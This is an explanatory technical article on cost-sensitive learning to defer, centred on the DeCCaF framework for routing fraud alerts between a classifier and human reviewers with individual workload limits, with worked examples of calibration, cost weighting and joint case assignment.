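# Cost-sensitive deferral to human reviewers with limited workloads: DeCCaF and its successors

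## Deciding which cases a limited human team should review

Banks and online merchants use machine-learning models to screen payments and account applications for fraud, and employ analysts to check the cases that look suspicious. The models usually raise more alerts than the analysts can review. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe a typical arrangement in which thousands of purchases arrive each day, the model handles most of them, and people review the most difficult 5% or so. A deferral system is software that determines whether the model's answer stands or a person takes over each case and, where there is a team, which person.

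One crude way to cope with a shortage of reviewers is to cap alerts at the number they can handle. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a penalty notice from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes how U.S. Bank did this with money-laundering alerts. In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators, and it capped alerts from the six detection rules that produced the most. When staff sampled alerts that the caps had narrowly excluded, about half of the transactions they reviewed over one year led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank stopped the sampling and kept the caps. In June 2013 more than 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates) triggered alerts on wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

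Automated sorting can fail in the other direction, by closing cases that need review. In May, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to the OCC's *Consent Order*, the bank's automated triage system closed a very high percentage of all alerts, including some that needed further review. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

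A batch of cases arrives, for example one working day's worth, each with features such as the amount and the customer's history. A model estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent. The reviewers differ in skill, may be good at different kinds of case, and can each take only a limited number that day. Blocking an honest customer has a cost, and letting a fraud through usually costs more. The system must assign each case to exactly one decision-maker, keep every reviewer within capacity, and minimize the total cost of wrong decisions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF, the deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework, for this problem.

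### The best rule when reviewers have unlimited time

Researchers usually split a deferral system into two functions, a classifier and a rejector. The classifier takes the features of a case, x, and returns a label. The rejector takes the same features and returns a number from 0 to J, where J is the number of reviewers. A value of 0 leaves the case with the classifier, and any other value j sends it to reviewer j. The simplest measure of failure, the 0-1 loss, is 1 if the classifier or reviewer who decided the case was wrong, and 0 otherwise.

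The oldest rejectors depend only on the classifier. In rejection learning, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work, the system incurs a constant cost c for every case it declines to decide. A prediction made with confidence q is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the system should predict only when 1 − q is at most c, which means its confidence is at least 1 − c. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives this condition in its account of the method. With c at 0.1, the model keeps the cases on which it is at least 90% sure and passes on the rest.

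Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that rejection learning, with its constant penalty for deferring, is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer has the same loss on every case. In practice, a reviewer's loss varies from case to case. The paper's example is a melanoma-screening model that does badly on unpigmented melanoma. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send those cases to a doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at spotting them. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant with the reviewer's own loss on each case, and named the approach learning to defer.

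For a single reviewer, Mozannar and Sontag derived the rule that minimises the 0-1 loss: defer when the reviewer's probability of being correct, given the features, is at least as high as the probability of the model's best guess. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended it to a team:

- if P(classifier correct | x) is greater than P(reviewer j correct | x) for every j, the classifier decides;
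- otherwise the case goes to the reviewer with the highest P(reviewer j correct | x).

If the model is 80% likely to be right about a payment, one reviewer 85% and another 90%, the payment goes to the second reviewer. A reviewer can be more accurate than even the best possible classifier, because people may know things that aren't in the features.

The rule depends on estimates of these probabilities, which nobody observes directly, and on how well calibrated those estimates are. If a system gives a reviewer a 70% chance of being correct on some group of cases, and the estimate is well calibrated, the reviewer will get about 70% of them right. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Verma and colleagues showed that the choice of training loss can harm calibration. The softmax loss makes all the outputs sum to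 one, and estimates a reviewer's probability of being correct by dividing that reviewer's output by one minus the sum of all the reviewers' outputs. With two reviewers at 0.40 and 0.45, the first one's estimate is 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their one-vs-all alternative fits a separate yes-or-no model of correctness for each reviewer, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1 and prevents an error in one reviewer's estimate from affecting another's. They found trade-offs between the two methods in practice. DeCCaF's experiments later used the one-vs-all method as the main comparison.

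Even with perfect estimates, the rule fails when reviewers have limited hours. If one reviewer is more accurate than the model and all the other reviewers on every case, the rule sends that reviewer everything. Leitão and colleagues argued that this reviewer should get only the hardest cases, those on which the others are most likely to err.

Suppose Ana is 95% likely to be right on each of two cases, Ben is 90% likely to be right on the first and 60% on the second, and the model is less accurate than either of them on both. Without workload limits, Ana takes both cases. If each can take only one, giving Ana the first and Ben the second yields 1.55 correct decisions on average, while the reverse yields 1.85. Ana should therefore take the second case, even though she is no more accurate on it than on the first, because Ben is much less accurate there. Calibration also matters more when capacity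 is limited. Without limits, only the order of the probabilities within each case matters, but with limits the sizes of the gaps matter too, because the system has to weigh a gain on one case against a gain on another.

### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same, which rarely suits fraud. Let the cost ratio λ be the cost of a false positive (blocking a legitimate customer) divided by the cost of a false negative (missing a fraud). Count each missed fraud as 1 and each false positive as λ, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that a case is fraudulent, then calling it fraud has an expected cost of λ(1 − p), and calling it legitimate has an expected cost of p. Calling it fraud is the better choice when

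λ(1 − p) ≤ p, which rearranges to p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

Alves and colleagues use λ = 0.057 as their central value, so one missed fraud costs as much as about 17.5 false positives. The threshold for rejecting an application is then a fraud probability of 0.057/1.057, or about 5.4%. An application with a 6% chance of being fraudulent should be rejected, even though it is probably legitimate.

They calculated λ by working backwards through the formula from the score threshold at which their alert model wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applications. The threshold they print, about 0.051, gives a λ of 0.054, which differs slightly from the value they report. They warn that a different classifier would have produced a different λ for the same task, and that earlier work had found that the link between costs and thresholds doesn't always hold in practice.

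Unequal costs also change who should decide. A reviewer might wrongly reject 20% of applications like the one with p = 6% when they are honest, and miss 30% of them when they are fraudulent. If only accuracy mattered, the model should keep the case and accept it, since it will be right 94% of the time and the reviewer only about 79%. But sending the case to the reviewer lowers the expected cost by 0.025. The model's lower-cost option is to reject, at an expected cost of 0.054. The reviewer's expected cost is 0.057 × 0.94 × 0.20 for false positives plus 0.06 × 0.30 for missed fraud, or about 0.029.

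### Fees, team budgets and personal limits

Papers on deferral restrict the use of people in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A fee per deferral is a penalty added each time a case goes to a person. Madras and colleagues included a fixed fee in their loss, and Mozannar and Sontag allowed it to vary with the case. A fee discourages deferral but doesn't limit how many cases are deferred. At a fee of 0.02, the application above would still go to the reviewer, because deferring it saves 0.025. So would every other application like it, whether ten or ten thousand arrive that day.

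A team-wide budget caps the share of cases that people may review. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) derived the best policy for a given model when at most a share b of cases can go to people on average. The policy defers a case if the model's expected loss exceeds the expected human loss by more than a threshold. The threshold is zero if the budget covers every case on which people do better, and it rises as the budget tightens to keep the deferred share within b. With b at 5% and 4,000 cases in a day, people would get roughly the 200 cases where the model's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most. But the budget treats people as one pool, so it would allow all 200 cases to go to the same reviewer.

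A limit for each reviewer closes that gap. Alves and colleagues write the limits as a table with a row for each batch and a column for each reviewer. Each entry is the number of cases that reviewer can take in that batch. Monday's row might be 40, 60 and 0, because the third reviewer has the day off. Batch length matters too, because a reviewer who can handle 1,000 cases a month cannot take 300 of them on one Monday. A system that balances work only over the month can therefore still overload people on particular days.

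Fees could in principle imitate personal limits if someone raised the fee of each overworked reviewer until their workload fell within the limit. But those fees would suit only the mix of cases and the roster used to tune them, and rosters change as people fall ill, work shifts and take leave. Past decisions can't show who is absent today, so a rejector with the limits built in during training would need retraining when the roster changed. Alves and colleagues therefore keep the limits out of training. Their system learns to estimate how likely the model and each reviewer are to decide a case correctly, and it applies the limits only when it assigns the day's cases. This division makes sense as long as a reviewer's accuracy doesn't depend on their workload.

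### What earlier methods lacked

Until the early 2020s, research on learning to defer dealt largely with training methods and their theory. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), summarising the field since Madras and colleagues, lists a succession of surrogate losses, the tractable substitutes that training minimises because the 0-1 loss is too hard to optimise directly. Much of the theory concerned whether minimising a surrogate leads to the best rule. In 2022, Leitão and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, asked what would stop a firm from using these methods. Their short workshop paper argued from the structure of the methods and reported no experiments.

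The first obstacle Leitão and colleagues faced was that existing methods for teams needed a decision from every reviewer on every training case to learn how reviewers differ. Working teams don't produce such records, since colleagues have no reason to repeat each other's reviews. If every member reviewed every deferred case, a team of nine would get through only as many cases as one analyst. Mozannar and Sontag had suggested filling in missing decisions with a model of the reviewer. Leitão and colleagues replied that this fails when the recorded cases differ from the rest, as they do in fraud detection, where analysts mostly see cases with uncertain model predictions.

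Alves and colleagues later noted that the one-vs-all method doesn't require complete records. It can work with one decision per case, because each reviewer's model can train on just the cases that reviewer handled, although each model then has less data to learn from. Researchers were still trying to reduce the cost of complete records in 2025, when *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* proposed querying only some of the experts on each training example. The budget in that title limits queries during training, not reviewers' workloads.

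Leitão and colleagues also objected to training the classifier and the rejector together, because this can leave the classifier poorly trained on the cases it will pass on. Joint training does have a real benefit. Okati and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best model for full automation is no longer the best once people take some of the cases. Mozannar and Sontag expected the benefit to be greatest where data or the model's flexibility is limited. But when reviewers are away, the classifier has to decide the cases it was poorly trained on, and when a reviewer does take them, its predictions are of little help. For a team with an unpredictable roster, the objection seems to matter more than the benefit, though how much accuracy is at stake on either side depends on the task.

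They called the lack of explicit capacity management a "blind spot". That was fair for limits on individual reviewers but less so for limits on a team, which Okati and colleagues had treated the year before. Two years later, Alves and colleagues knew of only one method for several reviewers that controlled the number of deferrals, and it did so by setting a constant penalty for deferring to each reviewer.

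Some of the other gaps on the 2022 list concern incomplete data. A merchant that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer who declined it was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Fraudsters also change tactics in response to detection, and reviewers change as they learn, so a system needs to be updated using the partial data its own assignments produce. Leitão and colleagues also listed fairness, since both models and people can be biased against particular groups. DeCCaF addresses unequal costs, incomplete records of reviewers' decisions and individual workload limits, but it still assumes that every training case has a true label.

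## How DeCCaF estimates who will decide a case correctly

Before assigning a day's cases, DeCCaF estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent and how likely each reviewer is to decide it correctly. It learns to estimate both from past cases. For each one, the training data contain the features x, the true label y (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate), the cost c of a wrong decision, one reviewer's decision m and that reviewer's identity j. A row might describe a legitimate application with a cost of 0.057 that Ana rejected, with no record of what Ben would have decided.

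### Learning from one decision per case

Alves and colleagues label each row by whether the reviewer was right (m = y) or wrong. They then train a single model, the human expertise model, to predict that label from the features and the reviewer's identity. When a new case arrives, the system runs the model once for each reviewer, changing only the identity, to get a separate estimate for each.

One decision per case is enough because DeCCaF estimates each reviewer's success rate on each kind of case, not who would have been right on a particular past case. It can estimate Ana's rate from one set of cases and Ben's from another, just as a drug trial compares two drugs without giving both to the same patient. If reviewers see something besides the features, such as a fraud model's score, DeCCaF can use that as an input too.

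When only one person has decided each case, the data can't show whether, among cases with identical features, Ana and Ben tend to err on the same ones. A system that combined two opinions would need this information, but DeCCaF doesn't, because it gives each case to only one decision-maker.

### Why minimising log-loss gives probabilities

Both the classifier and the human expertise model minimise log-loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the more confident it was in the wrong outcome. If the classifier gives a case a fraud probability of s, its loss on that case is

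−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s).

For the human expertise model, let t be 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not, and let u be the predicted probability that reviewer j is right on a case with features x. The loss is

−t log u − (1 − t) log(1 − u).

Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all past cases.

Suppose Ana gets 70% of a certain kind of case right. If the model predicts a probability u that she is right on each of them, its average log loss is −0.7 log u − 0.3 log(1 − u). This is 0.693 at u = 0.5, 0.611 at u = 0.7 and 0.765 at u = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/u = 0.3/(1 − u), so the loss is lowest at exactly u = 0.7. For any other success rate, the loss is also lowest when u equals that rate. By contrast, the average absolute error, 0.7(1 − u) + 0.3u, is lowest at u = 1, so a model trained on it would predict that Ana is certain to be right.

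DeCCaF can therefore use its estimates directly in the optimal rule for reviewers with unlimited time, taking the larger of s and 1 − s as the classifier's probability of being correct. As the training data grow, the estimates approach the true probabilities and the rule's decisions approach the optimal ones, provided that the models are flexible enough to represent those probabilities and the records cover each reviewer on each kind of case.

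The guarantee is much looser with a finite amount of data. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) analysed a closely related loss. It adds the classifier's log-loss to a separate log-loss for each reviewer, but uses every reviewer's decision on every case. They proved that if each reviewer's loss counts in full, the system's error rate exceeds the best possible by at most √(2e), where e is the amount by which the combined log-loss exceeds its minimum. This bound holds for any number of reviewers. But even an excess log-loss of 0.005 allows an error rate 10 percentage points above the best possible, so the bound is of little use for predicting how a particular system will perform.

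### One shared model or one for each reviewer

The one-vs-all baseline estimates the same probabilities differently. In the original method, Verma and colleagues used one neural network with a separate output for each reviewer, so the outputs shared most of the network.

Alves and colleagues, who had one decision per case, instead trained nine independent models for the baseline, each on one reviewer's decisions. They gave DeCCaF and this baseline the same classifier. All the models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Because its reviewer models are independent, the baseline shares less across reviewers than the method Verma and colleagues published, so DeCCaF could beat the baseline without beating the original method.

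The reason to share one model across reviewers is that each reviewer's record contains few examples of the most expensive error, a missed fraud. In the main test setting, each simulated analyst had about 2,900 past decisions, and the team missed a fraud in about 1.9% of its decisions, or roughly 55 per analyst. A separate model would have to learn when Ana misses fraud from only those examples, while a shared model can learn from about 500 across the team. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) makes the same argument for large teams, warning that separate models can't use one reviewer's data to improve predictions about related reviewers, and that they take a lot of computing to run.

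Pooling helps to the extent that reviewers find the same cases hard. Alves and colleagues made all their simulated analysts depend to some degree on the score of the model that raises the alerts, so a shared model can learn a pattern common to all of them. If reviewers' weaknesses have little in common and each reviewer has a long record, separate models should do at least as well.

The trees in a shared model may make little use of the reviewer's identity, which is only one of many inputs. The model then gives nearly the same estimate for every reviewer, which may be accurate on average but is useless for choosing between Ana and Ben. Checking overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, so a firm would need to check the estimates for each reviewer separately. When Alves and colleagues did so, neither approach was better calibrated at every cost ratio.

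### Why the classifier learns from every case

DeCCaF trains its classifier on all the cases in the training sample, including the kinds that people will probably end up deciding. The classifier can therefore decide such cases when reviewers are away, which a jointly trained classifier may do badly.

Joint training has another problem when there are several reviewers. The softmax loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced for one reviewer, when extended to a team, divides a single total among the labels and the reviewers. If nine reviewers are each 80% likely to be right, the ideal outputs give all the labels together a share of 1/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 12%. Each training case also counts once for its label and once for every reviewer who got it right, so cases that most people find easy dominate the training. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) traced poor classifier training to these added reviewer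 terms, and found that with several reviewers the problem arises even without the extra assumptions required in the single-reviewer case.

Montreuil and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using simulated reviewers with largely overlapping skills. Adding redundant reviewers shouldn't make a system worse, but as the team grew from 8 to 32, the accuracy of the system trained with this softmax loss fell from 81.5% to 71.2%. A classifier working alone scored about 91%. DeCCaF can't have this problem because its classifier's loss doesn't include the reviewers' decisions.

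The same researchers also trained separate networks for the classifier and the reviewers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, either together or one after the other. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Letting the classifier and the reviewer estimates share a network added about 0.4 points, a small gain that DeCCaF misses by using separate models. But the loss trained the classifier on every case under both schedules, so the result doesn't measure what specialisation could add. The benefit that Okati and colleagues proved possible could still be large when the classifier is simple and the team's availability is steady.

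### Weighting the training cases by cost

The estimates described so far are for minimising the number of errors. To minimise the cost of errors instead, DeCCaF multiplies the loss on each training case by c, the cost of getting that case wrong. In the fraud problem, c is 1 for a fraudulent application and λ for a legitimate one.

The justification comes from a 2003 paper by Zadrozny, Langford and Abe. Let D be the distribution that cases come from, and E[c] the average cost. Imagine a second distribution, D̃, in which each kind of case is more or less common in proportion to its cost:

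D̃(x, y, c) = (c / E[c]) · D(x, y, c).

The error rate under D̃ is the average of c / E[c] over the wrong decisions made under D, so

error rate under D̃ = (average misclassification cost under D) / E[c].

Because E[c] doesn't depend on how the system decides, the rule that makes the fewest errors under D̃ also has the lowest cost under D. Multiplying each case's loss by c has the same effect as training on cases from D̃.

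The weights change what the predicted probabilities mean. For a case with a true fraud probability of p, the average weighted loss is −p log s − λ(1 − p) log(1 − s), which is lowest at

s = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

Among 1,000 applications with p = 0.02, the 20 frauds have a total weight of 20, and the 980 legitimate applications have a total weight of 980 × 0.057, or about 56. Fraud makes up 20/76 of the weight, so a perfectly trained classifier would output 0.26 for each of these applications. Reading that output as an ordinary probability would overstate the risk of fraud by a factor of 13.

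At the cost-based threshold of 5.4%, the weighted probability is 0.5. The classifier can therefore reject an application whenever its output exceeds 0.5, just as it would if all errors cost the same. The application from the previous section with a 6% chance of fraud gets 0.53, so the classifier's better option is still to reject it.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) had proved a corresponding result for two classes: multiplying the number of legitimate training cases by λ moves a classifier's effective threshold from one half to λ/(1 + λ). But Elkan advised against relying on this, arguing that changing the balance of the classes has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities. An unweighted classifier is also more practical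 because a firm that revises λ only has to move the threshold, whereas Alves and colleagues had to train a new classifier for each cost ratio.

For reviewers, though, moving a threshold isn't enough. On the 6% application, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants and misses 30% of frauds is right 79% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.029. A colleague who wrongly rejects 16% and misses 90% is right 80% of the time, but at an expected cost of 0.063. An unweighted estimate of correctness would therefore rank the colleague slightly higher. Weighting reverses the order, giving the first reviewer 0.75 and the colleague 0.45. The alternative would be to estimate each reviewer's two error rates separately, but that splits the records further and leaves few frauds to learn from.

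### Comparing weighted probabilities across cases

Within a single case, the option with the highest weighted probability of being right has the lowest expected cost. Comparing gains on different cases takes one more step. Let w = p + λ(1 − p) be the average weight of cases like this one. Then

expected cost = w × (1 − weighted probability of being right).

For the 6% application, w is 0.114. The first reviewer's lead over the classifier is 0.75 − 0.53 = 0.22. Multiplying this by w gives a saving of 0.025, which matches the direct calculation in the previous section.

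The factor w varies a lot between cases. At λ = 0.057 it is 0.076 for an application with a 2% chance of fraud and 0.53 for one with a 50% chance. Choosing a reviewer whose weighted probability is 0.1 higher than the classifier's lowers the expected loss by 0.0076 on the first application and by 0.053 on the second, about seven times as much. This difference matters only when two cases need the same reviewer and there isn't capacity for both, since with unlimited reviewers each case goes to the best decision-maker regardless of the others. DeCCaF's assignment program nevertheless adds up the weighted probabilities without multiplying them by w.

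Montreuil and colleagues describe a training target that avoids the problem. The reviewer's target becomes one minus the cost of the decision, instead of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The new target is still 1 for a correct decision, but it is 1 − λ for a false positive and 0 for a missed fraud. The estimate then approaches one minus the expected cost, which is on the same scale for every case. Alves and colleagues suggest that future work estimate costs directly by regression for tasks such as payment fraud, where the loss varies between transactions.

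### When past records mislead

This assumes that each reviewer's performance on cases like today's can be predicted from the records. As far as case assignment was concerned, DeCCaF's test met this assumption by design, because Alves and colleagues assigned each past alert to an analyst at random, which firms seldom do.

Routing by recorded features does limited harm. If Ana has handled all the large payments, the model can still learn how she does on them, but its estimate of how Ben would do is mostly guesswork. Routing by information that isn't in the data is worse. Suppose half the cases with the same recorded features are hard, and a supervisor can tell which. Ana gets 90% of hard cases and 98% of easy ones right, while Ben gets 80% and 96%. If the supervisor gives Ana all the hard cases and Ben all the easy ones, the records show Ana at 90% and Ben at 96%. The model will estimate that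 Ben is more accurate, although Ana is better at both kinds, and more data collected under the same routing won't correct the error.

The selective labels problem also distorts the estimates. DeCCaF's test data include a label for every application, but a real bank has labels only for the applicants it accepted. If the bank trains only on accepted applications, wrongful rejections are missing from the data. In the earlier example of an application with a 6% chance of fraud, the reviewer who wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants and misses 30% of frauds then appears to be right 97.7% of the time. A harsher colleague who rejects 60% of honest applicants and misses 10% of frauds appears to be right 98.4% of the time, even though this colleague's decisions cost about a third more. Counting every rejected applicant as a fraudster would be no better, because every rejection would then count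 as correct.

Leitão and colleagues pointed to a way of comparing decision-makers despite the missing labels, by how many cases each one declines and how much fraud each one lets through. If past assignment was random, these two figures are enough to rank reviewers by cost, because every reviewer faces the same rate of fraud. The difference in cost between two reviewers is then λ times the difference in their rejection rates, plus (1 + λ) times the difference in the share of their cases that are missed frauds. DeCCaF's losses can't use this comparison because they require a label for each row.

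Hospitals face a similar problem because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models on patients whose outcome is uncertain by using experts' guesses about what would have happened. Doing the same in fraud review would mean judging analysts partly by other analysts' guesses.

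Reviewers also change. If Ana's success rate on some kind of case rose steadily from 70% to 90% over the training period, the model would estimate it at about 80%. A reviewer who joins after training has no record. The 2025 paper on large populations of reviewers replaces the identity number with a few examples of a reviewer's past decisions, so a newcomer would need only a small labelled sample. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists other recent work on reviewers unseen in training and on data that shift over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) updates its deferral policy as completed reviews come in, instead of using fixed estimates.

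DeCCaF's own assignments would gradually make its records less random. Once it sends Ana mainly the cases she is good at, it collects little evidence about how she does on the others, and it may never detect that she has improved on them. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases. They suggest this mainly for fairness, because an analyst who receives the hardest cases will look worse in performance reviews, but they note that the random cases would also help retrain the system. Collecting this evidence would take up reviewing time, which is already scarce.

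## How DeCCaF assigns cases within workload limits

DeCCaF first estimates how likely the classifier and each reviewer are to decide each case correctly. It then considers all the cases in a batch together and looks for the assignment that maximizes the sum of these estimates without exceeding any reviewer's capacity.

### Recording who can take how many cases

The notation for capacity comes from *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group that introduced a dataset of simulated fraud reviews. The batch vector b has one entry for each case, which gives the number of that case's batch. The capacity matrix H is the table of personal limits from the first section, and its entry H(b, j) is the number of cases that reviewer j can take in batch b.

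If three applications arrive on Monday and two on Tuesday, then b = (1, 1, 1, 2, 2). If Ana can take two cases on Monday but is away on Tuesday, and Ben can take one case each day, the capacity matrix is:

| Batch | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (Tuesday) | 0 | 1 |

The two reviewers can cover all of Monday's cases, but on Tuesday the model has to decide one of the two.

No limit spans two batches, so DeCCaF can solve each batch separately. Merging the two days into one batch would give the system more choices and could never lower the best total. But it would let the system send Ana a Tuesday case while she is away.

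If Ben calls in sick, the firm only has to set his entry in H to 0 and rerun the assignment. Alves and colleagues compare this with a 2022 method for large neural networks made up of many smaller ones. That method lets engineers limit how much data each smaller network receives when the system runs.

### The assignment program

DeCCaF can accept a case automatically, reject it automatically, or send it to one of J reviewers, so each case has J + 2 options. It first fills in a table P, with a row for each case and a column for each option. Each entry is the estimated cost-weighted probability that the option leads to a correct decision. For the previous section's application with a 6% chance of fraud, the row would be 0.47 for accepting, 0.53 for rejecting, 0.75 for the first reviewer and 0.45 for the colleague.

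Another table of the same shape, A, records the decisions. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if case i gets option j, and 0 otherwise. Writing Hⱼ for reviewer j's capacity in the current batch, the program is

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1 for every case i, so that each case has exactly one decision-maker;
- Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ = Hⱼ for every reviewer j, so that each reviewer gets exactly Hⱼ cases;
- every Aᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

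With unweighted probabilities, the sum is the expected number of correct decisions in the batch.

The program as printed needs two corrections. Alves and colleagues write "arg min" before the sum, which would select the assignment with the fewest expected correct decisions. They clearly mean "arg max", since their stated aim is to maximise the probability of correct decisions. They also apply the workload limit to all J + 2 options, although H has columns only for the J reviewers. The simplest reading is that H limits only the reviewers' workloads and the classifier decides the remaining cases.

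The two automatic options can share one column containing the larger of their probabilities. Unless a rule limits how many applications the classifier accepts or rejects, there is never a reason to choose the label with the lower estimated probability.

### Exact quotas and upper limits

The program above sets an exact quota for every reviewer. Alves and colleagues note that the equals sign can be replaced with "at most", which makes H an upper limit, as it is in *FiFAR*. This small change makes the program behave differently.

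Exact quotas can be impossible to meet. If the reviewers' quotas add up to 200 and only 150 cases arrive, no assignment satisfies them. Upper limits always allow at least one assignment, because the classifier can take every case. Exact quotas also fix how many cases the classifier decides, since it gets whatever is left after the quotas are filled. They can force bad assignments too. Suppose Ben is one case short of his quota, and the best case left for him is one that the classifier has a 95% chance of getting right and he has a 90% chance of getting right. He has to take it. With an upper limit, the classifier could keep the case.

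A firm might still want quotas, for instance to keep reviewers in practice or to collect evidence about all of them. It could also set a minimum and a maximum for each reviewer, which avoids most of the bad assignments on slow days.

In DeCCaF's experiments, Alves and colleagues made the assigner give each of nine reviewers and the classifier about a tenth of the alerts. They acknowledge that a real classifier has practically unlimited capacity, but explain that they wanted to test whether the methods could model every reviewer. The experiments therefore measure how well DeCCaF distributes a fixed amount of work, but not how well it would decide how much work to send to people.

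### Assigning cases in order or all together

A simpler method goes through the batch one case at a time and gives each case to the best reviewer who still has a free slot. Alves and colleagues used it for the one-vs-all baseline, which has no built-in way to handle capacity.

The weakness of the simpler method appears with only two cases. Ana and Ben have one slot each, and their probabilities of being right are:

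| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Case 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

If the cases are assigned in order, case 1 goes to Ana, who is slightly better at it. Case 2 then has to go to Ben, and the total is 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. The joint program assigns case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana, for a total of 0.85 + 0.95 = 1.80. This loses 0.05 on case 1 but gains 0.35 on case 2.

If case 2 had arrived first, the in-order method would have found the better assignment by luck. Sorting the whole batch from highest to lowest probability would also work here, but not in general. If Ana's probabilities were 0.95 on case 1 and 0.90 on case 2, and Ben's were 0.90 and 0.60, sorting would give case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben, for a total of 1.55. Swapping the two cases would give the best total, 1.80.

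With only two decision-makers, sorting cases by the gap between them is enough to find the best assignment. If Ana has to take Hⱼ cases and Ben the rest, the best assignment gives Ana the Hⱼ cases on which her lead over Ben is largest (or her deficit is smallest). The team-wide budget of Okati and colleagues works the same way, with the model on one side and people on the other. With three or more decision-makers, each case has several gaps, so no single ranking of the cases determines the best assignment.

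Joint assignment can't do worse than in-order assignment on the estimated total, because it searches every assignment the in-order method could produce. Whether it does better on real decisions depends on how accurate the estimates are. DeCCaF's experiments can't isolate the effect of joint assignment, because DeCCaF assigned cases jointly while the one-vs-all baseline assigned them in order, and the two methods also estimated reviewers' accuracy differently.

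In the *FiFAR* experiments, Alves and colleagues isolated the effect of the assignment method by using the same estimates for joint and in-order assignment. They measured cost by counting each missed fraud as 1 and each wrongful rejection as λ. They varied the batch size, the share of cases deferred, the absence rate and whether capacity differed between analysts. For teams that included every type of simulated analyst, joint assignment had the lower cost in eight of the sixteen reported settings and in-order assignment in five, with three ties. On average, joint assignment's cost was less than 0.5% lower.

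Joint assignment had a much larger advantage with some other teams. When every analyst relied heavily on the model's score, its costs were about 10% lower on average. It also did better in every reported setting with analysts who relied on only a few features. With the group that *FiFAR* treats as standard, its cost was never lower, and in one setting it was 777 compared with 757.

Alves and colleagues suggest that the analysts who relied on the score or on a few features were easier to model, which fits the pattern. An optimiser favours assignments with high estimates, some of which are high only by mistake. If Ana and Ben are both right 80% of the time on two cases, but the model estimates 90% for Ana on one and 90% for Ben on the other, the program will assign the cases that way. The estimates add up to 1.8 correct decisions, but the true average is 1.6. Searching the whole batch gives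 the optimiser more of these overestimates to select. In the mixed-team settings, the estimates were poor enough that sending cases to analysts at random cost less than either method.

Joint assignment also delays decisions, because the system has to wait until the batch is complete. That may be acceptable for account applications that arrive overnight, but not for a card payment that needs an answer within seconds.

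### What a reviewer's time is worth

The program has an equivalent form in which each reviewer charges for their time. Give reviewer j a price vⱼ per slot, and send each case to whoever has the highest value of Pᵢⱼ − vⱼ. If the resulting assignment fills every quota exactly, it is optimal. The reason is that the total for any assignment that fills the quotas can be written as

Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢⱼ − vⱼ) Aᵢⱼ + Σⱼ Hⱼ vⱼ.

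The last sum is the same for all of these assignments. Choosing the highest Pᵢⱼ − vⱼ for every case makes the other sum as large as possible, so no assignment that meets the quotas can have a higher total.

In the two-case example, let v₁ be Ana's price and v₂ be Ben's. For Ben to get case 1, his net value has to be at least as high as Ana's:

0.85 − v₂ ≥ 0.90 − v₁, which means v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0.05.

For Ana to get case 2,

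0.95 − v₁ ≥ 0.60 − v₂, which means v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0.35.

Any difference from 0.05 to 0.35 therefore supports the best assignment. With v₁ = 0.20 and v₂ = 0, for example, case 1 is worth 0.70 with Ana and 0.85 with Ben, while case 2 is worth 0.75 with Ana and 0.60 with Ben. At either end of the range, one case is worth the same with either reviewer, so v₁ and v₂ alone don't determine who gets it.

The ends of the range are the amounts by which the total would change if one person had both slots. If Ana had both and Ben none, the total would be 1.85, a gain of 0.05. If Ben had both, it would be 1.45, a loss of 0.35. Both cases have to go to a person and both slots have to be filled, so only the difference between the prices matters, and raising them by the same amount doesn't change the assignment.

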